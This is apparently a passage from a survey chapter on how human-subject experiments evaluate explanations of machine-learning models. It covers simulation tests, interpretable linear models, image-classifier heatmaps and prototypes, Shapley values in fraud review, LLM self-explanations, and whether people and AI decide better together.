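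Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, say that no earlier simulation test had included this control. They also tested people on cases that had not been explained to them, because a LIME explanation includes the output it predicts and would give away the answer. They chose cases so that the model was right half the time. If the bank's model were right on 90% of applications, an experienced loan officer could score about 90% by giving her own opinion. Finally, they required an answer for every case, so that an explanation method could not get a high score by covering only a few easy ones.

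They also ran *counterfactual simulation* tests, in which the participant sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for an edited version of the input. Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested asking participants to make the edits themselves, but this is harder on a large scale.

### Which explanations helped people predict a model

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census-style data whether someone earned more than $50,000. The students saw one of five kinds of explanation. Besides LIME, these were:

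- *Anchor*, which gives a rule under which the output will very probably stay the same.
- *Decision boundary*, which edits the input step by step until the output changes.
- *Prototype*, which shows the most similar example that the model has stored.
- *Composite*, which combines the other four.

The next table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last two columns group the same responses by type of test.

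| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME's on the income data and the prototype method's on the counterfactual test. If no explanation worked, chance would still produce about one significant change. But the margins of error were 8 to 13 points either way, so some of the other methods may also have helped.

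The same students took each test before and after they saw explanations. There was no separate control group, so even the small gains could have come partly from practice.

In one example, the model classified a film review containing "a bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. When the review was edited to say "teary" instead, the output changed to negative. Anchor's rule did not help predict this change because it applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet". With all the methods together, only 7 of 13 answers were right.

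The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave LIME and the composite the highest ratings, although the composite did not clearly improve their predictions. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted more accurately after seeing an explanation they rated highly. Users' ratings of an explanation are therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it helps them predict the model's outputs.

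### Clear models and missed mistakes

People can find a model easy to predict and still find it hard to correct. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in all estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Within each group, some people saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predicted prices, so differences between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

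In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions most accurately. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box did. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates, because it was more accurate on average than they were.

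The model made a large mistake on an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. It added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so the bathrooms alone added $1,050,000. People who could see the weights had the information to notice this, but they corrected the price less than people with a black box did. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, found the same result. On a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights did not significantly change how far people departed from the model's price.

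The third experiment asked for an estimate before and after people saw the model's prediction, to measure how much they moved towards it:

*weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|*

Suppose someone first estimates $800,000, the model predicts $1,200,000, and they then change their estimate to $1,000,000. The weight they gave the model is 200,000 / 400,000 = 0.5. Again, people gave about the same weight to the clear two-input model as to the eight-input black box. But those who saw a clear model corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already looked closely at each apartment.

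Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights overloaded people with information and distracted them from noticing when an apartment was unusual. Their fourth experiment supports this, because the difference between clear and black-box models essentially disappeared when they added a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights also made the worst price estimates on ordinary apartments.

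The participants were members of the public, and in the first three experiments they earned a flat fee regardless of performance. A professional valuer might study the weights more carefully. Still, a linear model with two inputs is about as readable as a model can be, and reading it didn't lead these participants to catch an obvious error. A warning about unusual inputs seems to have helped them more, and developers can add one to a black-box model too.

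### Believing wrong predictions

Kim and colleagues tested explanations of image classifiers on 950 people in 19 studies. The explanations came from Grad-CAM and BagNet, which produce heatmaps, and from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which use prototypes. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. In one task, participants saw a bird photograph with an explanation of the model's prediction and said whether they thought the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species, without the names, and picked the one they thought was correct.

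| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct species picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. With Grad-CAM, they believed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones.

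The last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly. When the model was wrong, people with Grad-CAM picked the right species 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, and people with BagNet did so 32.0% of the time. The explanations therefore helped least when a user would most need them. Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, so a method can depend on what a model has learned and still not help people catch the model's errors.

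Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust a model even when it is wrong. Their experiment can't fully establish this, because no group judged the predictions without explanations. Such a group would have had no basis for judging, since the species names were hidden. Some participants may have tended to answer "correct" regardless of the explanations.

People's judgments of which parts looked alike also differed from the prototype models' scores. The correlation between people's similarity ratings and the model's scores was 0.06 for ProtoTree, and there was no significant relationship between them for ProtoPNet.

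*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hides the models' similarity scores and asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities. The criticism is fair, and HIVE's results apply to simplified explanations. But Kim and colleagues simplified them because the full ProtoTree, with 511 decision nodes, overwhelmed people in pilot studies. A hospital or bank that used the full version would face the same problem.

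Even so, participants liked having explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without them only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses, or 10.9 points in high-risk ones.

### Shapley values in fraud review

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested Shapley values, a popular kind of explanation that divides a model's output among its inputs. Suppose a fraud model's average score is 0.10 when no details of a payment are revealed. The score is 0.30 when only the amount is revealed, 0.20 when only the country is, and 0.70 when both are. Revealing the amount first adds 0.20, and revealing it after the country adds 0.50, so the amount's Shapley value is the average, 0.35. The country's value is 0.25, and the two add up to the total increase of 0.60.

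The result depends on what the method substitutes for inputs not yet given to the model, just as deletion tests depend on the replacement value. The study compared eight ways of choosing these substitutes, and a version with no explanation, in 3,735 case reviews drawn from five datasets, including real card payments. Participants saw the model's score, a chart of the four most important inputs and short written reasons. They then decided whether the case was risky, said how confident they were and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

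The table shows four of the eight variants. The insertion score comes from the automatic test described earlier, and higher is better. The other columns are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Clarity is compared with the average across variants, while confidence and accuracy are compared with having no explanation.

| What replaces unknown inputs | Insertion score | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
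|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values from cases with a chosen range of model outputs | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| Zero | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Values from similar cases | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Values drawn separately for each input | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |

People found the two variants with the best insertion scores the most confusing. The variant that used zero also did best on the deletion test. Across all eight variants, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that none of the standard automatic measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on fewer inputs were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

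No variant reliably improved accuracy, but three clearly raised confidence. If people were highly confident in half of their decisions without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to about 61%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Their results are a reason to worry about it but don't prove that it happened, because people can become more confident without accepting more wrong scores.

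The accuracy estimates are also imprecise. If people were right 80% of the time without explanations, a rough calculation for the variant in the last row puts their accuracy with explanations between 76% and 87%, so a useful gain is still possible. The study is a rare test with expert users, but only five of its 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, too few to establish how explanations affect experts.

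### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which people may find easier to use than charts. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether such explanations help people predict the answers of GPT-4, an older model, to yes/no questions that require some reasoning. Participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, and predicted its answer to a changed version of the question. They then did the same with GPT-4's explanation in view.

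With explanations, the 28 participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The accuracy gain is small enough to be due to chance, but the confidence gain is much less likely to be. Participants' accuracy also fell by two points on one of the seven kinds of changed question, although Hong and Roth write in their abstract that explanations consistently improve accuracy for both people and language models.

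Participants' comments suggest why the gain was so small. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, but not when the new question changed a condition they hadn't mentioned. They sometimes misled people. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and assumed that GPT-4 would also call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this as an example of a persuasive detail that didn't determine the model's answer.

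Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model by about 30 percentage points and of a stronger one by about 15, compared with two points for people. On questions that people also answered, the language model agreed with them only about 60% of the time, and random guessing would give 50% agreement because the questions are yes/no. Language models are therefore poor substitutes for human participants, at least in this experiment.

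*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) adds that a language model may ignore the explanation and, for instance, predict another model's answer by answering the question itself. This is a problem for the growing number of studies that use language models because they are faster and cheaper than people. Some of these studies, such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), compare a model's written reasoning with lists of the words that mattered most to its answer. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that written reasoning helps much more with predictions, but the result would be more convincing if it also held for people.

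### Do people and AI make better decisions together?

Users care less about predicting a model than about making good decisions with it. Researchers often ask whether a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone. This is a demanding standard. If a doctor is right 80% of the time, the AI 85% and the two together 83%, the AI has helped the doctor, but the AI alone would have been right more often.

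Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, discuss Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 74 studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Adding explanations did not change these overall results.

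People with advice from an AI can be more accurate than the AI alone, even without explanations. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), the AI was right 58% of the time. People who had its advice were right more often, whether they saw important features, similar examples, both or no explanation. The group with no explanation beat the AI by 4.5 to 12.7 percentage points, and the ranges for the other groups were similar or slightly lower.

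Explanations may make people rely on an AI too much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which people who saw explanations sometimes deferred to the AI instead of evaluating its suggestions. It also cites a study in which doctors changed correct diagnoses to match an AI's advice. But it mentions a systematic review that found that under-reliance on AI is more common than over-reliance, so making people more sceptical isn't always an improvement.

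*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists the measures of reliance in use, including how often people agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes/no cases. A person who always agrees with it has an agreement rate of 100% and is right 80 times, while a person who disagrees only when it is wrong has an agreement rate of 80% and is right every time. Researchers therefore need to report agreement separately for the AI's right and wrong answers.

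### Did the experiments use the wrong tasks?

Berger and colleagues argue that most experiments give people no chance to learn when an AI is reliable. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether each answer was right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included feedback in any condition.

They re-analysed the results, comparing the joint performance of a person and an AI with that of the better partner alone, in standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, joint performance was 0.31 lower (95% interval: 0.48 lower to 0.11 lower). With both explanations and feedback, it was 0.30 higher, but the interval ran from 0.18 lower to 0.48 higher. Feedback made little difference in studies without explanations. One interpretation is that people need to see how often an AI's plausible reasons turn out to be wrong before they can use those reasons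 well.

This idea is promising but still weakly supported. Only 24 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, compared with 148 with explanations alone. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Feedback is also hard to get in many settings where people want explanations. A bank doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan, and a doctor may not learn for years whether a diagnosis was right. If explanations help only when feedback is quick and accurate, the experiments without such feedback may realistically reflect those settings.

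Berger and colleagues also cite Hullman and colleagues' argument that some experiments give participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to find the right answer. This may well account for some null results, but it doesn't explain the apartment experiment, where the screen showed both the weights and the number of bathrooms. It also doesn't explain why explanations helped so little when people only had to predict a model's output, the task an explanation of the model should help with most directly.

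### Starting from a stated use

It is better to choose tasks by first deciding what an explanation is for, as Valerie Chen and colleagues proposed in *Towards Connecting Use Cases and Methods in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021). Doshi-Velez and Kim had made a related suggestion, a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and in each cell a measure of how well people did the task with that method. Patterns in the table might reveal which tasks need similar explanations. They suspected that this would depend partly on the time available, the user's expertise, and whether she needs to understand one decision or the whole model.

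Most of the table is still empty, and filling it in would be expensive. In nearly all the experiments in this section, people judged one case at a time. In the pneumonia example, by contrast, a doctor reads the whole model and has a developer correct it before anyone uses it on a patient. People's failure to catch a wrong price on one apartment isn't strong evidence that experts would fail to correct a model this way.

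To test that use, researchers could plant errors in several of an additive model's curves. Some doctors would see the curves, and others would see only the model's predictions for a set of patients. Both groups would have the same amount of time to look for mistakes. The researchers would count the errors each group found and the correct parts of the model it wrongly changed. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend a comparison with explanations written by people. If doctors found more errors with a colleague's notes on the model than with its curves, the developers would know that the curves could be improved.
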